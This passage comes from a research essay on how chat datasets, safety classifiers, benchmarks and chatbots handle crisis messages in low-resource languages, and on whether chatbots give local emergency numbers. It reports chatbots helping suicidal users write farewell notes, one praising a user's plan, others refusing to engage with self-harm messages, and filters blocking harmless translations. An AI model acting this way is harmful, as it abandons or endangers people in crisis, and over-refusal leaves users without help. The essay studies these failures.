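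However, Olmo 3 mostly learns from WildChat's prompts rather than its original replies. For the Instruct models, Ai2 replaced replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the Think models, DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies used in fine-tuning. If Olmo 3 gives the woman in Kano an American number, it may have learned this from one of those newer models.

Ai2's choices also narrow the range of languages. It used only English WildChat prompts for reinforcement learning. Its filters for the fine-tuning data removed examples with too many Chinese characters in the reasoning, which could exclude some conversations in Chinese, WildChat's second most common language. Most of the deliberate multilingual training comes from Aya, a separate dataset that supplies 99,987 of the Instruct fine-tuning prompts.

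At the stand-in rate of 0.086%, about 260 of the 302,406 WildChat prompts would be related to self-harm, or roughly one in every 8,300 fine-tuning examples. If 0.01% of the WildChat prompts were in Hausa, there would be about 30 Hausa prompts and about a 3% chance that at least one concerned self-harm. Ai2's filtering could make the real numbers lower.

### Safety classifiers

When a safety classifier such as OpenAI's moderation tool flags a message, the company running a chatbot can display a crisis line, pass the conversation to a more careful model or block a reply. If the classifier does not flag the message from Kano, the company takes none of these steps.

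Zheng and colleagues built such a classifier from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each of five categories, including self-harm, they took the top 1,000 messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They added 1,000 ordinary messages and 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each label, and fine-tuned the open model Vicuna-7B on this data. On their difficult moderation test, Vicuna's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71.

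Only 863 conversations in the dataset have a self-harm flag, so 1,000 messages may be most of the dataset's flagged self-harm messages. If they follow the dataset's overall language mix, about 780 are in English and only one is in a language that makes up 0.1% of the dataset. One message cannot cover the ways people say they want to die in that language. OpenAI's tool also selected the examples, so any expression it never flagged would be missing.

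The test result is some evidence against this worry. The new classifier caught many messages that the older tool had missed, so it must have learned something more general than a list of flagged phrases. Zheng and colleagues give only one score for the whole test, so it is unclear whether the classifier also generalises across languages.

Training on local data can improve a classifier. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore trained partly on Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation tools across 17 benchmarks, but training it on directly translated data made it worse. Another study in the review found that translating a message into English before classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier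 for most low-resource languages. Both studies dealt with harmful or toxic content, and an indirect plea for help may lose more in translation than an insult does.

Local examples can come from language models as well as real logs. The CultureGuard project used language models to generate examples suited to each culture and had native speakers check them. Its classifier, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, also worked in languages outside its training data.

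### Testing

Missing test questions make it easier for a developer to release a bad model without noticing, though they do not make the model itself worse. If the test questions come from chatbot logs, a model's score depends mostly on what the most frequent users ask.

Zheng and colleagues made one such test, Arena-Hard-200, from the 200 most challenging prompts they found in part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They had GPT-3.5 score each prompt on how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. A short message about a sister who has swallowed pesticide would probably score low even in English, because it is not a clever question.

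Researchers often narrow the selection further. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests models only on English WildChat conversations with five to ten exchanges, and excludes those that Detoxify rates as toxic. These filters may suit the study's purpose, but its results would be the same even if a model failed completely in Hausa.

WildChat can also influence pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. To help choose the text for pretraining, Ai2 measures how well trial models predict the chatbot replies in WildChat. If WildChat has hardly any Hausa, text that helps a model with Hausa would do little to improve its score on this measure.

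Health benchmarks have similar gaps, although they draw on other sources. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. Self-harm appeared in 36 questions (0.19%) and suicidal ideation in 73 (0.39%).

| Source of questions | Questions | In English | Mention suicidal ideation | Mention self-harm |
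|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-style questions (two benchmarks) | 6,663 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Medical forum posts (one benchmark) | 5,081 | 100% | 62 | 31 |
| Simulated chats and wearable data (three benchmarks) | 6,963 | 90.2% | 9 | 5 |

English accounted for 96.4% of the questions. All 682 in other languages came from one of the six benchmarks, HealthBench, a set of simulated chats from OpenAI. HealthBench contained 14 of the mentions of suicide or self-harm, so at most 14 could be in another language. If those 14 had the same language mix as the rest of HealthBench, two or three would be. A model could give a dangerous answer to all 14 and lose less than half a percentage point on HealthBench.

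Rajkomar and colleagues also labelled each question's region, but they illustrate the geographic gap with diseases. Malaria appears in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, while COVID-19 appears in 365.

None of the six benchmarks comes from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, so adding conversations to those datasets would not fix the benchmarks. Rajkomar and colleagues stress that they have shown that tests are missing, not that models perform worse. Only direct tests can show whether models misjudge urgency in the languages the benchmarks leave out.

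### Other explanations

Uneven pretraining text is probably the most important rival explanation for a model's behaviour in low-resource languages. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about six trillion tokens, or pieces of words, before fine-tuning. If very few of them were in Hausa, the model may not understand the message from Kano, and a few hundred Hausa emergency conversations in the fine-tuning data might not help. Lemofouet and colleagues name uneven pretraining among the main causes of weak safety behaviour in these languages.

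A model that understands Hausa poorly should also give poor answers about recipes and school homework. If a model handles those well but fails in the pesticide emergency, a lack of suitable emergency examples in the datasets becomes a more plausible cause.

Weak translation could also be responsible. Developers often fill gaps by translating English training examples, and the quality of the translations matters a lot. In a Hindi study in the review, 40,000 quality-filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A model trained on poor translations could misread a desperate message or reply confusingly, even if WildChat contained plenty of emergencies.

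Gaps in public datasets probably don't matter much for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because the companies that make them have private logs. Those logs include conversations like the Sudanese volunteers', whether or not WildChat has anything similar. The companies have not made public how much of this material they use for training, or in which languages.

Developers also create safety training data rather than relying only on chat logs. Olmo 3's Instruct fine-tuning includes 110,295 safety prompts from three datasets. A company could also train its model to follow a rule that it should find out where someone is before giving a phone number. That rule could help the woman in Kano more than thousands of logged conversations would, provided that the model also follows it in Hausa.

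Private logs and written rules probably affect the large commercial chatbots much more than WildChat does. The public datasets are more likely to affect open models such as Olmo 3 and the smaller models that researchers build in the same way. Even for those models, pretraining is likely to be a larger problem than the gap in the chat datasets for a language like Hausa.

### Transfer between languages

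Cross-language transfer means that training in one language improves a model's behaviour in others. It can happen because a model represents an idea in partly the same way across languages. If transfer worked perfectly, the model could learn how to respond to poisoning from English examples and apply this in Hausa, so the missing Hausa conversations would matter much less.

Recent measurements show that safety behaviour learned in one language can carry over to others, but not reliably. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training a model in English to refuse harmful requests does not ensure that it refuses them in other languages. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages but did little for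 a 70-billion-parameter model.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusals in English, and how much of it appears when harmful requests are in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the signal remained. The paper suggests that the models represent the meaning of a request but fail to connect it to a refusal, partly because literal translations and locally adapted versions of a request looked almost identical inside the models. This evidence compares only two versions of the prompt, so it doesn't prove that the models understand Hausa as well as English.

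Training on human feedback also appears to be less effective in low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that such training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones.

Developers may be able to improve the transfer of safety behaviour between languages without collecting many new conversations. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies the parts of a model responsible for this transfer and focuses training on them. In examples from three less-resourced languages, the original model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and the retrained one refused. The retrained model answered harmless requests about as readily as before.

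All four papers are about refusing harmful requests, but the woman in Kano needs an answer. A model that refused everything in Hausa would do well on many of these tests and be useless to her. In a more relevant case from the review, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, described toxic local products in Hausa as safe for humans. A similar mistake could kill someone who has been poisoned, although the study did not trace the error to missing conversations.

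Transfer is also more useful for some parts of an answer than for others. Advice on keeping an unconscious person's airway open applies in every country, so a model can reasonably carry it over from English. Emergency numbers and local names for pesticides vary by place, so the model needs another source for them. Strong transfer could even make the wrong-number problem worse, because a model that uses English first aid advice in its Hausa answers could also include 911.

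### An experiment to test the cause

To find out whether missing emergency examples cause bad answers, researchers could take one base model and fine-tune several copies that differ only in the language and region of those examples. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its training data is public. Each copy would get the same standard training plus one of these sets:

| Extra examples | Language | Where the people are |
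|---|---|---|
| 1,000 emergencies | English | United States |
| 1,000 emergencies | English | Nigeria |
| 1,000 emergencies | Hausa | United States |
| 1,000 emergencies | Hausa | Nigeria |
| 1,000 everyday requests | Hausa | Nigeria |

The four emergency sets should cover the same dangers, with replies of equal quality. Native speakers should write or check the Hausa, since the experiment might otherwise measure the effects of bad translation. All the copies of the model, and one trained with no extra examples, would then answer the same new cases in both languages. Clinicians and Hausa speakers would grade the answers without knowing which copy produced them. The researchers should repeat the training several times, because two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance.

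If the copies trained on Hausa emergencies handled Hausa cases better than those trained on English emergencies, the language of the examples would matter. They would also have to beat the copy trained on everyday Hausa requests, because otherwise the improvement might come from more practice in Hausa. If the English and Hausa copies did equally well and both beat the copy with no extra examples, what the model learned from English emergencies would have carried over to Hausa. Comparing the copies trained on the two English sets would show the effect of region, for example if one suggested help in Nigeria and the other suggested 911.

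Adding everyday requests in a missing language could also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning on a new language had this effect even though the examples were harmless. The benefit of the added emergency examples would have to outweigh this harm.

None of the studies above runs this experiment. The Hugging Face model page *Olmo-WildChat* describes a similar design. Its maker fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 WildChat conversations and also trained four variants on different halves of that sample, divided by values such as "individuality and personalization" instead of language or region. The page gives no test results.

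The same approach would work for a safety classifier, using distress messages in different languages as the training examples. Measuring the effect of missing tests requires another kind of evidence, such as a record of whether developers fix failures in Hausa once a Hausa emergency test exists.

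## Whether models recognise urgency in other languages

Suppose a man in Mekelle, in northern Ethiopia, tells a chatbot in Tigrinya that his wife gave birth an hour ago and is still bleeding heavily. The chatbot might misread the message, read it correctly but treat it as a routine question about recovery, or recognise the danger but reply in Tigrinya he can't understand. Translation tests roughly measure how well a model reads and writes a language, but not whether it notices danger. Tests that measure this are rarer and often cover only one or two languages.

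### Reading and writing the language

The main test material for crisis translation is TICO-19, a collection of COVID-19 text that people translated from English into more than 30 languages. According to *TICO-19* (2020), public and private organisations started it together because the pandemic had overwhelmed charities such as Translators without Borders.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four open models on about 2,000 sentences in each of 30 languages. Meta's NLLB-200 is a dedicated translation system, X-ALMA is a language model adapted for translation, and Aya-101 and Llama 3.2 are general-purpose language models.

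They scored the translations with spBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of word pieces a machine translation shares with a human one, so a correct translation in different words can score badly. Ticona and Anastasopoulos treat about 30 as the minimum for conveying usable meaning, and they recommend more than 50 for communicating with the public. The best score was 16.76 for translation into Tigrinya and 20.82 for translation into Sorani Kurdish.

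Three of the four models were weaker when translating from English than into it. NLLB-200, the best overall, averaged 32.4 from English and 41.4 into English. X-ALMA was the exception, averaging 16.6 from English and 10.0 into English, although the paper calls the weakness systematic across models. These results suggest that a model may interpret the message from the man in Mekelle more accurately than it can write a reply in his language.

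Some of the scores for individual languages look wrong. On chrF++, a second measure that also compares sequences of letters, NLLB-200 scored 22.8 into Latin American Spanish and 62.1 into Nigerian Fulfulde, a language with far less digital text. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested seven commercial systems on the same material. All seven scored above 71 into Spanish, and the four that could translate into Fulfulde scored below 24. Ticona and Anastasopoulos probably listed some results under the wrong language. Their Tigrinya and Sorani results seem sound because they closely match the commercial ones.

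Bansal and colleagues compared Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three OpenAI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They counted a translation as usable if it scored at least 45 on chrF++ and 30 on BLEU, an older metric related to spBLEU. The table gives chrF++ scores from 2026.

| Language | Into English, GPT-4o | Into English, GPT-5.4 | From English, GPT-5.4 | From English, best system |
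|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 36.6 | 56.8 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| Amharic | 51.4 | 60.7 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 41.8 | 49.5 | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| Somali | 53.9 | 59.1 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Hausa | 53.8 | 57.8 | 48.9 | 53.4 |
| Swahili | 63.5 | 68.1 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

The gap in reading has narrowed. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o when translating Ethiopian Tigrinya into English, enough to pass both thresholds. Writing has improved much less. Google's score for translating into Ethiopian Tigrinya was 25.8 in 2023 and 25.4 in 2026. Of the languages Translators without Borders had marked as priorities, only Khmer and Lingala had a fully usable system for translation from English.

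Four people also checked samples of the translations into English. They rated 85.1% of Gemini's sentences from Eritrean Tigrinya as usable but found critical errors in 6.6%. Nobody checked translations from English, so the poor results for translation into Tigrinya are based only on automatic scores. These scores can understate quality in languages with complicated word forms, because a word with one wrong ending doesn't count as a match.

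Some of the translation errors would hide an emergency completely. Gemini translated a Fulfulde speaker's worry about chest pain as "My heart is aching and I am very troubled." A model responding to that translation might offer comfort for heartbreak. In several other Fulfulde sentences, Gemini translated the word for fever as "frog".

Content filters also blocked many harmless sentences when OpenAI's models were translating them into English. With GPT-5.4, they blocked 27% of the sentences from Lingala, 17% from Sorani Kurdish and 5% from Hausa. Bansal and colleagues don't know whether the filters misjudged good translations or reacted to offensive mistranslations. They used the models through Microsoft's Azure service, so ordinary ChatGPT users may not face the same blocks. Gemini and Claude did not have this problem.

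TICO-19 is also an imperfect stand-in for calls for help. Only 104 of its roughly 2,100 test sentences come from medical conversations, and most of the rest are from Wikipedia and scientific papers. In Dinka and Kanuri, two of the weakest languages, models often invented the whole conversational part. A good average score could therefore hide failures on the few sentences that most resemble a frightened person's message.

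### Rating the urgency of a disaster

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested urgency separately. They had ChatGPT-4o-mini write short disaster scenarios, chose 100, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200. Llama 3.2 then gave each scenario one of six labels, from Not Urgent to Critical. The instructions and examples in the prompt were in the same language as the scenario.

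| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Tornado in a city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rapidly rising rivers | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Strong winds, minor damage | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No valid label |

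Ticona and Anastasopoulos selected these four scenarios because their labels varied most, so they are extreme cases. Still, an emergency service that sorted messages with this model could send a team to a gas leak reported in English but leave it for later if the same report came in Marathi.

The model judged urgency poorly even in English, rating a request to trim trees before strong winds as more urgent than a request to open shelters beside rapidly rising rivers. The test used a version of Llama 3.2 that has only about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and officially supports eight languages, which do not include Marathi, Chinese or Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages it failed to give a valid label for at least 80% of the scenarios. These results are a reason for caution about running a small model on a cheap computer in a disaster zone, but they are weak evidence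 of how ChatGPT or Gemini would rate the same scenarios.

Translation explains some of the variation. The Chinese version of the gas leak scenario can be read as a leak of "atmosphere", and the Marathi version of the wind scenario leaves out the request for help. But the Marathi and Amharic versions of the gas leak scenario still mention a large leak and the need to send teams immediately. A competent reader would still see an emergency in them, so the labels Low and Not Urgent look like model errors. Ticona and Anastasopoulos had too little data to measure how closely translation quality correlates with urgency errors across the whole set.

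They also report that people, unlike the model, rated the scenarios consistently in every language. The raters were eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each student rated half the scenarios in English and half in their first language, so for each language, one speaker rated a given scenario in English and the other rated its translation.

The published charts do not support the claim of consistency. One shows how people's labels changed between English and translation, and the other shows how the model's labels changed. The left chart is described in the text as the human one, but the text's example for people (66.7% of Very Low scenarios changing to Low) appears in the right chart, and its example for the model appears in the left.

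The percentages in each chart fit exactly 100 scenarios, so the counts can be worked out. The English and translated labels match for 17 scenarios in the right chart and 37 in the left. Shuffling the translated labels at random would produce about 22 matches in the right chart and 34 in the left, so neither chart shows clearly more agreement than chance. If the right chart shows the human labels, as the example suggests, five of the seven scenarios that people labelled Critical in English became Low or Not Urgent in translation.

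The human chart shows implausibly little agreement about which disasters are urgent, so it may contain a mistake. Ticona and Anastasopoulos also point out that people used the six labels in similar proportions in each language, but two people can use each label the same number of times and still disagree about every scenario. Without a correction, the study is weak evidence that human judgments of urgency stay the same across languages.

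The chart averages the model's ratings for each scenario over 13 languages, so a Critical in one language and a Not Urgent in another come out somewhere in the middle. The individual labels, like those for the gas leak, are better evidence of instability than the chart.

### Health messages in Latin letters

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study from India, does more to separate misreading a message from misjudging its urgency. The researchers sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation. The messages were in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Annotators labelled each one as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell.

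Most of the Hindi messages (83%) and Telugu messages (73%) were romanised, meaning typed in Latin letters. A test that uses only the native scripts would therefore miss how most of these speakers write.

The researchers gave the models a list of emergency symptoms and told them to choose "emergency" over "insufficient information" when in doubt. The table shows how the four strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B) labelled the emergencies on average.

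| Model's label for an emergency | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Not an emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |

The models missed about a third of the emergencies in every form, including English. People might also disagree about some of these, since two annotators gave the same label to only 87.5% of a sample of 200 messages. Romanised writing made little difference to the number of emergencies caught, but the models classified fewer romanised emergencies than native-script ones as harmless, and more as lacking enough information. The delay may be short if the system then asks a question, but a bleeding woman could wait for hours if it puts vague messages at the back of a queue.

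Most of the drop in overall accuracy came from non-emergency messages, which the models labelled correctly 83.4% of the time in native script but only 67.4% in Latin letters. They also raised false alarms on 7.4% of the non-emergency messages in Latin letters, about twice the rate for native script, and each false alarm takes up a nurse's time.

People who write in Latin letters may also write about different problems. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the same 453 HealthBench prompts about emergency care into all six South Asian languages, in both scripts. Performance was on average 5.4 points lower in Latin letters, measured by weighted F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

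The researchers then looked for the cause in the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reasoning showed an understanding of the message, regardless of whether the final label was right. In 72.6% of Qwen's errors on real romanised Hindi messages, it had understood the message but misjudged the urgency. The share was only 26.1% in Telugu and 19.4% in Kannada, where Qwen had usually failed to understand the message.

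On the HealthBench prompts that Qwen seemed to understand in both scripts, it scored 74.8 in native script, 74.7 in English and 70.9 in romanised text. On these prompts, Qwen no longer did worse in native script than in English, but it still did worse in romanised text. This conclusion assumes that GPT-5.1's judgment was correct and that Qwen's written reasoning reflects how it reached its label, and neither is certain.

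Converting romanised messages into the native script before a model assesses them can make it miss more emergencies. When GPT-4o had to rewrite every romanised message this way and reason about it before choosing a label, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share rose instead to 69.3% when GPT-4o labelled the original messages first, then rewrote and reconsidered only those it had marked as "insufficient information". The same method raised Qwen3-80B's share from 63.9% to 71.5%.

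Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap between scripts could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one organisation. They in effect assume that a model sorts one message from each of the 41 million people the organisation has reached since 2014. They also assume that 56% of messages are romanised, which matches the share in a sample they had balanced across languages. The true number could be very different, and most of the errors would probably involve routine questions.

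### Suicide risk and newer models

Tests of current models in suicidal crises are mostly in English. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations with messages written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model met 71.4%, and replies written by clinicians met 98.7%. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards outside help in 35.3% of conversations.

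Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* covers an audit by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Axios does not mention which languages Transluce used. If they were mainly English, the audit shows progress in English, and the gap between English and any language in which models did not improve would have widened.

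The studies in other languages are narrower. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two widely used models judged mental-health stigma and the severity of depression differently in English and Chinese. The researchers used translated datasets and caution that small changes in meaning in translation may have affected the results. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) covers depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. None of these studies includes Tigrinya, Hausa or Burmese.

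*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tests whether language models can identify at-risk callers in real calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. The researchers fine-tuned five models on transcripts in Levantine Arabic and on English translations of them. The models could sort calls into two risk groups from the Arabic transcripts. In both languages, the best model was better at identifying high-risk calls than the wider group of calls with some risk.

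The study shows that a model trained for the purpose can recognise urgency in an Arabic dialect. The helpline's operators ask callers a fixed set of questions about suicidal thoughts, so the transcripts probably contain direct answers. An ordinary chatbot has a harder task, because a user may only hint at what they intend and the chatbot has to decide whether to ask.

System cards, the reports companies publish about new models, contain some multilingual safety results. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences across seven languages, including Arabic. Like other tests of refusals, this one does not show whether the model would recognise the urgency when an Arabic speaker is saying goodbye.

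In the card for its later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic reports some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with these by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. A charity that builds its own chatbot on the same model would not automatically get those instructions, so its users could receive worse answers than claude.ai users.

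It is unclear whether the gap in recognising emergencies has narrowed. Finding out would require giving the same messages in the same languages to several generations of models. Bansal and colleagues did nearly this for translation, but no comparable series seems to exist for urgency. The prompts from *Script Gap* would be a good starting point, because they already exist in six South Asian languages and two scripts.

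### Whom crisis text collections serve

Collections of crisis text could help fill the gaps in chatbot datasets, but most contain messages to the public or text about a disaster, and few contain requests for help. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), one of the newest, consists of warnings for authorities to send. It starts from 1,000 English descriptions of events, each paired with a warning that a language model wrote using advice from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Native speakers translated the warnings into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek, and the researchers replaced the American emergency number 911 with the European 112.

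They used the collection to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. In all five languages, the fine-tuned model's warnings were closer to those in the collection than the original model's were. At the best setting, the average score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1, rose from 0.211 to 0.331. Part of the gain came from length, because the original model's warnings were much too short. Native speakers compared the fine-tuned model's warnings at different settings but did not compare them with the original model's, so no human judged whether the training improved the warnings.

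The main users of CrisiLangs would be civil protection offices in Europe. Faster warnings in Greek or Bulgarian could save lives during a wildfire, and a tourist or migrant worker from one of the five language groups might benefit too, but a Syrian refugee in Germany who reads only Arabic would not. The collection covers explosions, fires, attacks and natural hazards, but not medical or suicidal emergencies as such. It also trains a model to write warnings on behalf of the authorities, and a person trapped by a flood writes quite differently, often with less information and more spelling mistakes.

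Gonella and colleagues also list collections that are closer to the messages a chatbot receives. Kawarith contains Arabic tweets about crises, and another project ranks requests for help that people posted in English, Spanish and Turkish during natural disasters. HumSet, by contrast, consists of humanitarian documents in English, French and Spanish, which are more useful to aid agencies than to the people those agencies serve.

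TICO-19 has a much more suitable set of languages, including Tigrinya, Dari, Hausa, Somali and Burmese, but its sentences were translated from English and mostly give information about COVID-19. The WhatsApp messages from India and the helpline calls from Lebanon come from people seeking help, but they cover only a few languages. A test for cases like that of the man in Mekelle would need messages written by Tigrinya speakers, and midwives or doctors to decide which were urgent.

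## Whether chatbots send people to help that exists where they are

A chatbot that recognises an emergency still has to direct the person to help. Tests usually check whether the reply contains a referral, and some check whether the phone number is for the right country, but they rarely check whether anyone would answer the phone or come to help.

Suppose someone who is alone writes to a chatbot, "I took a lot of painkillers on purpose and now I'm scared." The person could be in London, Warsaw or Khartoum, writing in English, Polish or Arabic. A useful referral takes five steps.

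| Step | London | Warsaw | Khartoum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | Clear in English | Probably clear in Polish | Probably clear, though dialect may make it harder |
| Infer the place | English could come from almost anywhere | Polish strongly suggests Poland | Arabic could come from more than 20 countries |
| Find a current number | 999 for an ambulance | 112 for an ambulance | Any number online may date from before the war |
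| Know whether the service works and can be reached | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | The hospital may be closed or the road too dangerous |
| Offer an alternative if not | A taxi or a friend's car | A taxi or a friend's car | A neighbour, a nearby health worker or local volunteers |

A mistake at any of the five steps can make the others useless. If a chatbot got each step right 80% of the time, independently, only about a third of its users would receive a usable referral (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is a hypothetical figure, since nobody seems to have measured all five steps together.

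Some kinds of help are hard to reach even in London. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) reports that more people in the UK are turning to chatbots for their mental health, often because of long National Health Service delays. An ambulance would still come for the overdose, but someone told to "see a therapist" might wait months.

Psychiatrists are scarce in much of the world. According to Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, nearly half of all people live in countries with fewer than one per 100,000 inhabitants, and sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000.

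### American numbers by default

The largest test of whether chatbots give the right country's numbers comes from Wrocław, Poland. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*. The researchers based their test messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common tool for assessing suicide risk, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The messages began with "I feel very depressed" and ended with a user about to take a bottle of pills. The researchers checked whether each chatbot responded consistently, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and was clear about its limits.

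Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots: 24 mental-health chatbots and five general-purpose ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. When the user wrote "I think I will do it", one chatbot praised the user's determination and asked to hear more about the plan.

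Twenty-three of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of them initially gave numbers for another country. Most of the wrong numbers were American. So at most five of the 29, or about one in six, gave a correct number without being told where the user was. After the researchers added the location, just over half of the chatbots gave the right number.

The chatbots that improved had needed the user's location. Nearly half of all the chatbots still failed after they had it, so they either lacked the right number or did not use it.

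The finding that no chatbot was adequate depends partly on the standard used. Pichowicz argues that a chatbot should tell a suicidal user directly that it cannot help and that they should call a professional immediately. That is defensible in Warsaw, where a professional can answer, but in Khartoum a chatbot that did nothing more could leave the person without help.

The test also gives little evidence about the chatbots most people use, since 24 of the 29 tested were specialised products. Crisis support in such products seems weak more generally. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* rated the crisis support in commercial AI mental-health apps and found a mean score of 24.9 out of 65. The best app, Wysa, scored 40.3.

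The Verge, a technology news site, ran a smaller test in December 2025 that included more of the big general-purpose chatbots. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart describes how he told each chatbot from London that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and wanted the number of a crisis line.

| Chatbot | First response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Correct UK services |
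| Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Meta AI | Refused to respond |
| Grok | Refused to engage, but named an international suicide-prevention association |
| Replika | Ignored the message and talked about its own name |
| Earkick and Therachat | US numbers only |
| Ash | The US 988 line |

Meta AI gave numbers for Florida after Hart removed the mention of self-harm. Meta called this a technical glitch, and a later attempt produced local resources.

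When Hart used a VPN to appear to be in another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable numbers for that country. The message contained no clue to the location, and a language model cannot learn a user's internet address from its training data, so the software around the model must have passed on the location or added the local numbers. The numbers a chatbot gives therefore depend on product design as well as training data.

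Other results in the test support this explanation. The chatbots gave suitable local resources once Hart said he was in the UK, so many of them could find the right numbers. Claude and Meta AI could also tell where he was when he asked them. Their makers had the location and the numbers, but had not made the chatbots reliably use the location to choose the numbers.

A company can direct users to local help without changing the model's reply. In October, Ash gave Hart only the American line. When he tried again, the reply was still wrong, but a box appeared with the correct UK services and a link to a helpline finder.

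Training data may still explain why chatbots default to American numbers, and more Polish conversations could make them more likely to answer a message in Polish with a Polish number. That would not help a Polish speaker in London, who needs a British number.

The results come from one reporter, Hart, sending one explicit message, so they can't be used to estimate any chatbot's failure rate. The message also asked for a phone number, which made the first step easy.

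A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had reported that ChatGPT referred suicidal users to 988 in the US, to Samaritans in the UK and to the website findahelpline.com everywhere else. Under that rule, the users in Warsaw and Khartoum would both get a web address. OpenAI had begun to add local resources in the US and Europe and planned to expand to other markets. In August 2026 a spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT connects people with "local crisis resources such as 988 in the US" (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). The statement does not specify what someone in Sudan would see.

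Even when researchers assume the user is in the United States, models often give incomplete referrals. Rein and colleagues examined 200 DistressBench conversations in which a model recognised a suicidal crisis but missed a recommended step towards help. The model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of these conversations and offered no way to reach human help in 5.5%. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

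The DistressBench criteria assume American crisis services. A model tuned to score well on them could give American crisis numbers to people elsewhere even more often, unless the product also supplied the user's location.

### Referrals in real health conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations instead of invented messages. The study grouped the 202,590 donated conversations described earlier by similar topic and selected 15,555 about health. GPT-4o-mini then labelled what the user wanted in each message, such as general information or advice about a symptom.

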